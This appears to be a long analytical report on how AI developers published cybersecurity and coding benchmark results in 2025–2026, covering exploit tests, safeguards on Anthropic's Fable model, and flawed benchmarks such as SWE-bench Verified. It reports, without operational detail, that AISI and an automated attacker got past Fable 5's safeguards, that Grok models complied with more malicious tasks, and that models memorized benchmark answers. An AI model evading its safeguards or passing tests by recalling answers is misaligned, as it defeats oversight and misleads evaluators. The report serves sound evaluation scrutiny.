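Anthropic built the Firefox test with Mozilla. The model receives 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all caused by flaws that Mozilla fixed in version 148. It has to turn a crash into an attack that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. It gets five attempts per group, or 250 in total. The test is easier than attacking the real browser because it uses only the JavaScript engine, without the sandbox.

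Mythos Preview's full-exploit score was 72.4% in April and 70.8% in June, a difference of four attempts. Anthropic says in the June card that all the models used the same scaffold, so it probably re-ran Mythos Preview. If so, the lower figure is the right one to compare with Mythos 5's 88.4%.

The Mythos Preview card also reports that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed them, the model's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, although it still achieved at least partial success in 85.2% of attempts. The original test therefore mostly measured how reliably a model could recognize and exploit those two flaws.

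Anthropic left this harder version out of the June and September cards. It would have helped show whether Mythos 5.1, which scored 98.0% on the original test, has learned to exploit many different flaws or exploits the same two almost every time. The difference matters for predicting how well the model could attack software that lacks those two easy flaws. The original test also has almost no room left to measure improvement in the next model, because Mythos 5.1 failed only five of 250 attempts.

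Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87.2% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, but Opus 5 completed the attack in only 52.4%, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5. Nearly all the difference therefore lay in the last step, which a single combined figure would have hidden.

OSS-Fuzz is an internal Anthropic test in which the model must find a flaw in an open-source program without any clues. The test uses about 830 entry points to such programs, all with inputs known to cause a crash. The grade rises from 0.2 for a crash that corrupts memory to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.

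On this test, finding flaws and exploiting them follow different trends. Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all found a crash in 77–80% of targets, with no clear order among them. The number of top scores rose from 12 to 13 to 17 across the Mythos models, and Anthropic called the last increase "a step up". It may be, but 17 is only about 2% of the targets, and a count this small can easily vary by three or four by chance. Opus 5 got four top scores, and the gap between that and Mythos 5's 13 is much less likely to be chance.

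Anthropic reports several ExploitBench figures that are easy to mix up. Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 12.61 of the 16 steps per attempt, or 79%, and Mythos 5 completed 10.75, or 67%. The June card also gives a figure of 78% for Mythos 5, but this appears to count the steps the model completed in any of three attempts. Comparing it with Mythos 5.1's per-attempt average of 79% would suggest almost no progress between the two models.

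The counts of complete attacks have a similar problem. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 gained full control on more than half of the 41 flaws, and that Mythos 5.1 did so in 222 of 410 runs (54%). Both figures are a little over half, but the second is a more demanding measure because a flaw counts toward the first if a single run succeeded.

OpenAI's 100% for Astra also differs because it pools five attempts. If Mythos 5.1 had a 54% chance of success on each flaw in each run, it would succeed at least once in five runs on about 98% of the flaws. Some flaws are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the two models may be much closer than they seem from scores of 54% and 100%.

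Memorization may also have helped Mythos 5.1, as OpenAI suspects it helped Astra. Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, after ExploitBench came out. Anthropic's protections against cheating stop a model from reusing a memory address it saw earlier, but they don't stop it from recalling a published attack. Anthropic's September card has no equivalent of OpenAI's set of newer flaws.

The fourth test is ExploitGym, which replaced CyberGym. Anthropic gives the results only in a chart, for time limits of two and six hours. OpenAI ran the same test but limited tokens instead of time, so the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic also let each model judge whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw. Experts had checked the judging method, but a lenient model could still score higher than a strict one with the same attacks.

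### One model under two names

Since June 2026 Anthropic has released its most capable model in two forms: Mythos, for vetted users, and Fable, which anyone can use. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that both are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When these safeguards detect a risky request in Anthropic's apps, a weaker Opus model answers instead.

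A cyber score can therefore describe the underlying model, the product that the public uses, or the weaker model behind the product. The differences are very large. This table shows what happens when a user of the June models asks for help writing an exploit.

| Form of access | Who answers | Full exploits in the Firefox test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, for vetted users | Mythos 5 | 88.4% |
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | Opus 4.8 | 8.8% |
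| Fable 5 through the programming interface, default settings | Nobody, since the system blocks the request | No published score, presumably near 0% |

Other results carry over more easily between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its June launch post, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because they are the same model. The same reasoning would be badly misleading for hacking. Mowshowitz avoids some confusion by writing about Mythos by default and mentioning Fable only where the difference matters.

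Anthropic reports cyber scores for Mythos with the safeguards off but none for Fable. It infers that Fable 5's results would be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, because the safeguards consistently intervene during the tests. This inference is well supported. In ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so Fable usually did some work on the attack before it was flagged.

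Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse the request too, so its 8.8% could overestimate what an ordinary Fable user gets.

The substitution became harder to follow in September. Fable 5.1 still sends risky requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had since released Opus 5, which scored 52.4% on the Firefox test. Exploit-writing requests to the newest public Fable model therefore went to a weaker model than the one users could choose directly. Anthropic also began to let all Fable users search source code for vulnerabilities, but still blocked searches of compiled programs. Source code searches now use the full model, so the Opus 4.8 scores are too low for this task and the Mythos 5.1 results are a better guide.

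People who can't use Mythos directly can still receive some of its outputs. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that the risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a fix for a flaw or a security alert. Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests fixes, uses Mythos 5.1 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. Exploit-writing scores don't measure what such a product can do for those customers.

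The scores without safeguards are still the right ones for judging the danger, because safeguards can fail. Within a few hours, AISI got Fable 5 to answer single offensive requests. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long task. In Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of fairly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. If someone found a dependable way around Fable 5's safeguards, its ability would jump from roughly Opus 4.8's level to Mythos 5's.

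### Unpatched flaws and redacted reports

Most of Anthropic's scored tests use flaws that have already been fixed, so the company can describe the software and publish exact results without helping attackers. The exception is OSS-Fuzz, in which the model searches fully patched software and some of the flaws it finds may still be open. Anthropic therefore reports how many targets reached each level of severity without naming the targets. Readers can still compare the model's count of 17 with the previous model's 13, and the count gives attackers no useful information.

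Anthropic's broader statements are harder to check. According to *Section 3*, Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in open-source and closed-source software and write working attacks for them. But *Section 3* doesn't name the affected products, and, as with Astra's browser attack, readers can't judge how well protected the targets were.

Besides model cards, Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports, which cover all its models at once and explain how abilities, threats and safeguards fit together. The public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is redacted. Anthropic lists the scope of redactions among the recent changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy and discusses it in a separate section. The report also covers unreleased models, and one heading refers to a "Model 2". Such a label keeps the company's release plans private, but readers can't connect the assessment to a product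 until Anthropic identifies the model.

The best-documented redaction at Anthropic concerns the speed of AI research, not hacking. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Its summary refers readers to a fuller assessment from November 5, based on much more internal information from Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in that assessment that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

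Readers therefore got a conclusion without much of the supporting evidence, as they do with a bare verdict. They were still better off in one respect, because an outside group had seen the evidence and told them how important the missing part was. When a developer simply leaves out a cyber test, nobody tells readers how much the omission matters.

The reason for the redaction also affects how long it lasts. Describing a flaw stops being dangerous once people have installed the fix, but a method for speeding up research can stay valuable to competitors for years. Anthropic could also redact cyber results for competitive reasons, for instance if a training method that improved hacking also improved coding. Nothing in its 2026 cards suggests that it has.

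METR's summary also shows how much influence a developer can have over outside results in its own card. METR disclosed at the top of the summary that it drafted the text, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR also revealed that "Model 3 Early" in the November 5 assessment was the early version of Mythos 5.2 it had tested, so readers could match that part of the assessment to a model they can use.

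## xAI, Meta and developers that publish little

In spring 2025, neither xAI nor Meta had published a cyber score for its newest model. By mid-2026, both had published several. Both have also justified a release by comparing their model with other companies' models, which shows whether a model stands out but not whether it is dangerous. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba had published no cyber results for the models that the Future of Life Institute reviewed in 2025.

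### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, has two cyber scores, both measured with the safeguards off. Grok 4 answered 79% of the questions in WMDP Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, and solved 43% of the 40 tasks in Cybench.

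xAI concluded that Grok 4 was still worse than a human professional at carrying out an attack from start to finish. This conclusion came from outside testing, but xAI didn't name the testers, describe the tasks or publish the results. The two published scores can't replace that evidence. One comes from a quiz and the other from separate puzzles, and xAI gives no human score for either. The conclusion did affect the safeguards. xAI built special filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons, but for hacking it relied on its general policy of refusing clearly criminal requests.

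The table follows the scores through the next five cards: xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). (xAI began using the name SpaceXAI in 2026.)

| Model and date of card | Cybench | WMDP Cyber | CyberGym | Stated conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
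| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | 79% | – | Below a human professional in complete attacks |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 30% | 81.4% | – | Unchanged from Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 39% | 84% | – | Similar to other frontier models, well below human experts |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 53% | 91% | – | Not above the current frontier |
| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | – | 83.2% (stated in August) | 80.4%, later 79.0% | Most useful to defenders |
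| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | – | 90.1% | 79.7% | Gains mostly in defense |

Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on the quiz but much lower on Cybench, so a model's knowledge of hacking is evidently a poor predictor of its ability to hack.

Grok 4.1 scored 39% on Cybench. The benchmark has 40 tasks, and 39% of 40 isn't a whole number, so the score must be an average over several runs or come from a smaller set of tasks. xAI doesn't state how many attempts the model got. It described the result as similar to those of other frontier models, which was generous, since Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 89% when it was released later that month. Anthropic used its own scaffolding and ran fewer tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the 50-point gap.

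For Grok 4.20, xAI dropped its comparison with human professionals and argued instead that the model "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on Cybench and so doesn't substantially increase cyber risk. Grok 4.20 scored 53%, clearly below the 100% that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already reached. But no model could have exceeded 100%, so xAI's argument would have led to the same conclusion even if Grok 4.20 had achieved a perfect score.

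The frontier is also a doubtful baseline. Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview on the same day as the Grok 4.20 card, but it offered the model only to selected partners. Most attackers couldn't use it, so its existence doesn't make a weaker but publicly available model harmless. The refusals that xAI relied on were also becoming less dependable. On AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks that include cybercrime, Grok 4 complied in 14% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 30%.

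### New tests for Grok 4.5 and 4.6

SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Forkast, a trade publication, criticized the company for launching it without a model card or any safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI published the card six days after the launch.

In this card SpaceXAI replaced Cybench with CyberGym, which Anthropic had also used. No Grok model has a published score on both tests. The WMDP quiz is the only cyber test shared by Grok 4.20 and its successors, and Grok 4.5 scored eight points lower on it. Grok 4.5 is very unlikely to have been worse at hacking, so the quiz can't be used to link the Cybench and CyberGym scores.

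The first version of the card put Grok 4.5 at the top of the CyberGym chart with 80.4%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 73.7% and Opus 4.8 with 0.0%. According to a note, Opus 4.8 had refused every task. In a revised version, SpaceXAI took rivals' scores from their developers' cards where it could. Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1%, and Grok 4.5 dropped to third place behind two newly added models, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

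The scores changed again in August, when SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card listed GPT-5.5 at 81.8% and Grok 4.5 at 79.0% without explaining either change. Grok 4.5 had been almost seven points ahead of GPT-5.5 in July and was now almost three behind. Refusals may have lowered GPT-5.5's earlier score as well, since the same 73.7% appears in the first version of the July card. Grok 4.6 scored 79.7%, which is higher than Grok 4.5's restated score but lower than its original one. These three scores are close enough that the differences could be noise.

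Grok 4.6 scored only four points below GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, but its 39.8% on CVE-Bench was about half of what OpenAI's Codex-Max had scored in November 2025. SpaceXAI doesn't state how many CVE-Bench challenges it ran or what information the model received, so the setups may differ. If they are similar, Grok 4.6 was well behind OpenAI at attacking web applications, and the gap didn't show on CyberGym because strong models' scores cluster just above 80%.

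The card also includes SecureCodeReview, which scores how well a model repairs insecure code. Grok rose from 49.4% to 58.7% on it between the two versions. HackerBench is a set of CTF-style tasks, but SpaceXAI uses it to publish refusal rates. With its safeguards on, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or borderline requests. The card doesn't report how many HackerBench tasks the model can solve.

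SpaceXAI concluded that the gains were in defense "rather than end-to-end offensive use". Among the published scores, SecureCodeReview rose most, which is consistent with a gain in defense. But none of the tests requires a complete attack on a network, so the scores can't show whether the model improved at end-to-end offensive use. Outside evaluators tested an unrestricted version and agreed with the company's results, but SpaceXAI doesn't name the evaluators or their tests.

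None of these cards gives a numeric threshold for cybersecurity. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) lists offensive hacking among the abilities the company tracks. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI judges the model below the framework's safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge, but makes no such judgment about hacking. Readers therefore get hacking scores without a threshold verdict, whereas Google gave them a verdict without scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

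SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 in September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). *Introducing Grok 4.7* is the launch page from Cursor, the coding company that helped train the model. The page gives no cyber score, but it refers to a separate model card that includes safeguard tests, so the omission doesn't show that SpaceXAI stopped reporting on cybersecurity.

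### Meta's "moderate" verdict

Meta stated that it had tested whether Llama 4, its main release of 2025, could automate cyberattacks and exploit security flaws, but it gave no results. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (May 11, 2026) is much more detailed. Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small model for programming that anyone can download. It doesn't represent Meta's best work, and the company has a separate safety and preparedness report for another model, Muse Spark.

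Meta ran CWM and three popular downloadable models on the same tests. It scored the hacking tasks by pass@10, with 15 minutes for each attempt.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Cyber, part of the test | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Hack The Box machines taken over | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
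| Hack The Box steps completed, average | 41.0% | 54.2% | 53.7% | 41.9% |
| Attacks on compiled programs | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

CWM performed about as well as the models it was compared with, or worse. Meta inferred that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available, and rated CWM's cyber risk "moderate".

This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. It makes sense for a single release decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can already download an equally good one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, similarly argues that evaluators should ask how a model changes a credible path to harm, and likens this to the marginal-risk approach in US government guidelines.

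The weakness of judging a model's risk against models already available is that the baseline moves. Suppose the best downloadable model solves 25% of a set of hacking tasks this year, and another company releases one that solves 60% next year. Meta could then release its own 60% model, find that it adds little to what is available, and again call the risk moderate, even though it solves more than twice as many tasks as the previous year's best. The least cautious developer therefore sets the standard for everyone else, without anyone having to decide whether a 60% score is too high.

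Meta's framework does provide a fixed point of reference by describing two catastrophic cyber scenarios. In one, a model breaks into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. In the other, it finds and reliably exploits critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. The report gives no score that would indicate that a model is close to either. This hardly matters for CWM, which is far from both because it can't take over any of ten training machines, even with detailed hints. These low absolute scores support the verdict better than the comparison does. For a stronger model, the absolute scores and the comparison could support opposite verdicts.

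The three comparison models all came out in 2025, and the tests probably date from then too. Meta saw the low Cybench scores as a sign of "the current limitations of frontier LLMs", but Anthropic's best models had saturated Cybench by the report's date. The results apply to downloadable models from 2025, not the frontier of May 2026.

Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. A model that is no better at hacking than existing ones can still add risk if more people can run it. CWM, for example, matched Qwen3-Coder on Cybench with a fifteenth of the parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model), so it needs much less memory.

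Meta didn't test what happens when someone retrains the model to remove its refusals, because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for a downloadable model, because one expert can retrain it and share the result with others. Meta plans to include such retraining in future tests. It also acknowledges that it gave the models only basic tools, which may have lowered the scores.

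### Developers without published cyber results

The Future of Life Institute compared what developers disclosed about dangerous capabilities in July and November 2025. The last column of this table shows grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). These grades cover risk assessment in general, not just cybersecurity.

| Developer | Cyber results, July 2025 | Cyber results, November 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
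|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4: yes, without numbers | Llama 4: yes | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 3: none | Grok 4: yes | D- |
| DeepSeek | R1: none | R1: not mentioned | F |
| Zhipu, now Z.ai | GLM-4: none | GLM-4.6: not mentioned | F |
| Alibaba | Not covered | Qwen3-Max: not mentioned | F |
| Mistral | Not covered | Not covered | F |

A "yes" in these tables means only that the developer reported testing for cyber risk. In July the Future of Life Institute gave Llama 4 a "yes" based on a single sentence, but added that Meta had provided minimal details and no quantitative results. In November the institute left out that warning and credited Meta with threat modeling and specially built challenges, so the Llama 4 entry looks more substantial in the later table, although it still contains no score.

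"None" and "not mentioned" describe only what the documents contain. A developer may have tested a model without publishing the results, and a model with no published results may still be good at hacking. The Future of Life Institute found that R1's 22-page technical report contained nothing on safety evaluations. Zhipu's report on GLM-4 had one page on safety but no cyber results. The institute found no relevant card for Grok 3, so xAI's two scores for Grok 4 were a real change.

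The Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades are less specific. A company could get an F for risk assessment despite publishing cyber results, because the grade combines six indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the overall ranking while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards came out, so the ranking doesn't reflect the additional cyber tests xAI published that summer.

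The 2025 gaps may not persist in newer models. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that estimate also holds for hacking, V4 was roughly as capable as the leading models of late 2025, when OpenAI was already preparing for models that might reach High. The entries for R1 don't show how DeepSeek tested V4.

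Missing scores can also keep a model out of other companies' comparisons. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 card includes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in several coding charts, and Kimi K3 narrowly beats Grok 4.6 in one of them. But Kimi K3 is absent from the CyberGym chart. SpaceXAI took rivals' results for that chart from their developers' cards where available. Moonshot may not have published a CyberGym score, or SpaceXAI may have left it out. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing downloadable models.

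## Coding and cyber scores on launch pages

Besides a model card, a developer usually publishes a launch page, which announces the model to customers and the press. During 2026, OpenAI and Google moved cyber scores next to the coding scores on these pages and used the cyber scores to compare their models with rivals'. If developers had become more secretive about hacking, they would have dropped the cyber scores and kept the coding scores. The coding tests changed about as often as the cyber tests did.

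### Ten launches

The table covers ten launches from December 2025 to November 2026. Six are OpenAI's: *Introducing GPT-5.2-Codex* (2025), *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), *Introducing GPT-5.4*, *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), *GPT-5.6* (2026) and the Astra announcement. One is Anthropic's June announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the last three rows come from Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 product page as of November 30. The table therefore mainly reflects OpenAI's practice, and it starts too late to show how common cyber scores were on launch pages in 2024 and most of 2025.

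| Launch | Coding tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Professional CTF (chart) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Lancer | CTF |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | None, only the verdict "High" |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Expert-SWE | CyberGym, CTF |
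| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | FrontierCode (rank only, in the text) | No ability score in the text |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, Coding Agent Index | CTF, SEC-Bench Pro, ExploitBench, ExploitGym |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode 1.1, Coding Agent Index, an internal test | ExploitBench (old and new flaws), ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro, SRE-Bench |
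| Gemini 4 Carbon, by November 2026 | SWE-sweep, FrontierSWE 2, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | CWE-bench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, by November 2026 | SWE-sweep, Terminal-Bench 4.1 | None |
| Gemini 4 Neon, by November 2026 | CursorBench, Terminal-Bench 4.1, FrontierCode 2.0, SWE-sweep | CWE-Bench v2, SEC-Bench Pro, WebExploitBench |

Seven of the ten launches include a cyber score. Anthropic's page is hard to classify because the company published its comparison table as an image. In the text, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world, but gave no cyber figure or coding percentage. The page also includes charts of cyber tests, but they show how well Fable 5's safeguards stop it from hacking.

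GPT-5.4 is the clearest example of coding scores staying on launch pages while cyber scores disappeared. On its launch page in March, OpenAI reported a score of 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro and said it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, but it published the cyber scores only in the model card. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed GPT-5.4 on the GPT-5.5 page at 83.7% on CTF tasks and 79.0% on CyberGym.

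Cyber scores also moved higher on launch pages. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the CTF score was in an appendix. For GPT-5.5, CyberGym was in the main table near the top. SWE-Bench Pro had been in the equivalent table for GPT-5.4, but for GPT-5.5 it was only in the text and a longer table further down. (Anthropic's Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, 64.3% to 58.6%.) The opening paragraph of the Astra page includes the model's 100% on ExploitBench but no coding score.

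A simple explanation is that the cyber scores showed more progress. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's published score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 55.6% to 64.6%, while the CTF score rose from 67.7% to 96.7%. The CTF tasks may have changed, since OpenAI described the set only in April, as an expanded version of the hardest tasks in its cards. These scores also can't be combined with those in the cards, since GPT-5.4 scored 83.7% on the launch page and 88.23% in its card.

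### How SWE-bench Verified became the common figure

For a long time, developers competed on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* calls the former "gold standard". It consists of 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a fault and the code as it was before a programmer fixed it, and has to repair the code. A script then runs tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit only if its code passes every test.

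OpenAI published the set in August 2024 as a repaired version of an older test, SWE-bench, in which some tasks were impossible. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The set suited a launch page well because a script could grade it, the score was a single percentage, and the tasks were work that customers pay programmers to do. Customers who write software are also valuable to the developers. Fortune's *OpenAI GPT-5.2 launch aims to silence concerns it is falling behind Google* (2025) interpreted that launch partly as an attempt to win back coding customers.

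The tasks were also public, so outsiders could run them on every company's models, which they can't do with OpenAI's private CTF set. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one such setup. The model has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes each project's history after the bug report because it includes the human-written fix.

In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, summarized the scores for a committee of the US Congress. The best models scored roughly 60% at the start of 2025 and around 80% in early 2026, and Mythos Preview then reached 93%. Researchers had predicted in early 2025 that the score would be 87% a year later.

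Meserole used this history to argue that the hacking ability of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was not a sudden jump. SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence for this because it tests repairing code rather than hacking. Meserole also cited growing numbers of previously unknown flaws that AI systems had found in real software: one in a 2024 contest, 15 in a study in spring 2025 and about 20 by a Google system that summer. These counts are more relevant, but they come from different systems searching different software, so they don't show how quickly any one ability grew.

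### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores by the time of Meserole's testimony in June 2026. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

One problem was that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests require a function name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, but the model is told about only one.

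The other reason is that models had seen the answers, because the projects are public and AI developers train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found all three could reproduce details of some tasks or repairs from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one repair, including line numbers, when given little more than the task's identifier.

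These findings make the 93% for Mythos Preview hard to interpret. If 82 of the 500 tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above about 84%, and Mythos Preview would have had to pass at least 47 of the 82 to reach 93%. It may have memorized the repairs or guessed what the hidden tests required. OpenAI didn't include Mythos Preview in its memorization test, but it found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a detail from the project's later release notes. The rise from 60% to 80% is therefore better evidence of progress in programming than the rise from 80% to 93%.

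### Less than five months of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. The new test has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It was much harder for models at first. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* lists GPT-5 at 23.1% and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 at 22.7%. On a separate set of private commercial code, GPT-5 scored 14.9% and Opus 4.1 17.8%. Those lower scores are probably a better guide to how the models handle unfamiliar programs.

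The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI audited this test too, judging 200 of the 731 tasks broken in an AI-assisted review and 249 in a human review. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 8, less than five months after the recommendation.

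The faults could make a score of 80.3% too low or too high. Some tests reject correct repairs, while others are so incomplete that a partial repair passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that many task descriptions also include details of the human solution that the tests never check.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for its February decision, because a test whose answers have leaked can make rivals look better than they are. The July timing raises the same suspicion. The day after withdrawing its recommendation, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, far behind the 80.3% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But OpenAI printed both scores on the launch page, so it probably wasn't trying to hide the gap. OpenAI may have benefited from retiring the tests, but it also presented detailed evidence against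 both, and its own GPT-5.2 was among the models that had memorized answers.

### One model on two launch pages

Coding and cyber scores can change quickly. For example, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the new flagship in July and as the older comparison model on the Astra page in September.

| Test | July page | September page | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 88.8% | 37.3% | Version 2.1 to 4.0 |
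| Coding Agent Index | 80 | 65.1 | Version 1.1 to 1.4 |
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 72.7% | Nothing |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.6% | – | Dropped |
| CTF | 96.7% | – | Dropped |
| ExploitBench | 73.5% | 78.5% | Scoring formula and test systems |
| ExploitGym | 33.7% | 30.3% | Six-hour limit to token limit |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 71.2% | 79.1% | Grader |

Sol's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell over the summer because the test had become much harder. Comparing Sol's July score with Astra's 57.9% in September would therefore make OpenAI's new flagship look worse than the old one. The Coding Agent Index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has the same problem. Sol's score stayed the same on only one of the eight tests, DeepSWE.

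Coding scores are still easier to use than cyber scores, because launch pages usually include rivals' coding scores on the same version of a test. On the Astra page, OpenAI compared its models with four from Anthropic and Google. It left blank three of the 24 rival entries in the coding table and 15 of the 20 in the cyber table. In April, heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* had already criticized the lack of some rival scores, including on CyberGym.

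The Astra page reports Astra's 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro but leaves competitors' results blank, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra was ahead of other companies' models. The blanks don't necessarily mean that OpenAI was hiding a competitor's good result, since refusals can make a rival's public model hard to test.

### Google's comparison with rivals

Google's change was the largest. In February 2026, it gave a verdict but no cyber score in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November 30, its Gemini 4 product page listed cybersecurity scores in the same tables as coding, office work and science. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.8% on ExploitGym, compared with 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 34.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Neon scored 90.5% on SEC-Bench Pro, two points more than GPT-6.2 Sol.

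The cyber tests change from model to model even within this one page. Google listed ExploitGym for Carbon but not for Neon, replaced CWE-bench with a second version and added WebExploitBench. SEC-Bench Pro is the only cyber test that appears under the same name in both tables, and Neon scores 2.3 points higher than Carbon on it. Google published coding scores but no cyber scores for Hydrogen, the third model.

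Across the two tables with cyber results, Google's newest model has the best listed score in all six cyber rows but trails a rival in three of the eight coding rows. Google's models may have compared better with rivals at hacking than at programming. Google may also have chosen cyber tests that favor its models. The page doesn't explain how Google chose the tests, and five of the 15 rival entries in the cyber rows are blank.

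The page's results for SWE-sweep, a coding test, show how much the setup can affect such a comparison. Neon scored 39.0% and GPT-6.2 Sol 8.3% when each used its own developer's scaffolding, but with common scaffolding Neon scored 12.8% and Sol 11.6%. Google published both sets of results, which show that most of Neon's 31-point lead depended on Google's own scaffolding. The cyber rows have only one result per model, with no scaffolding listed.

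### Selling to defenders

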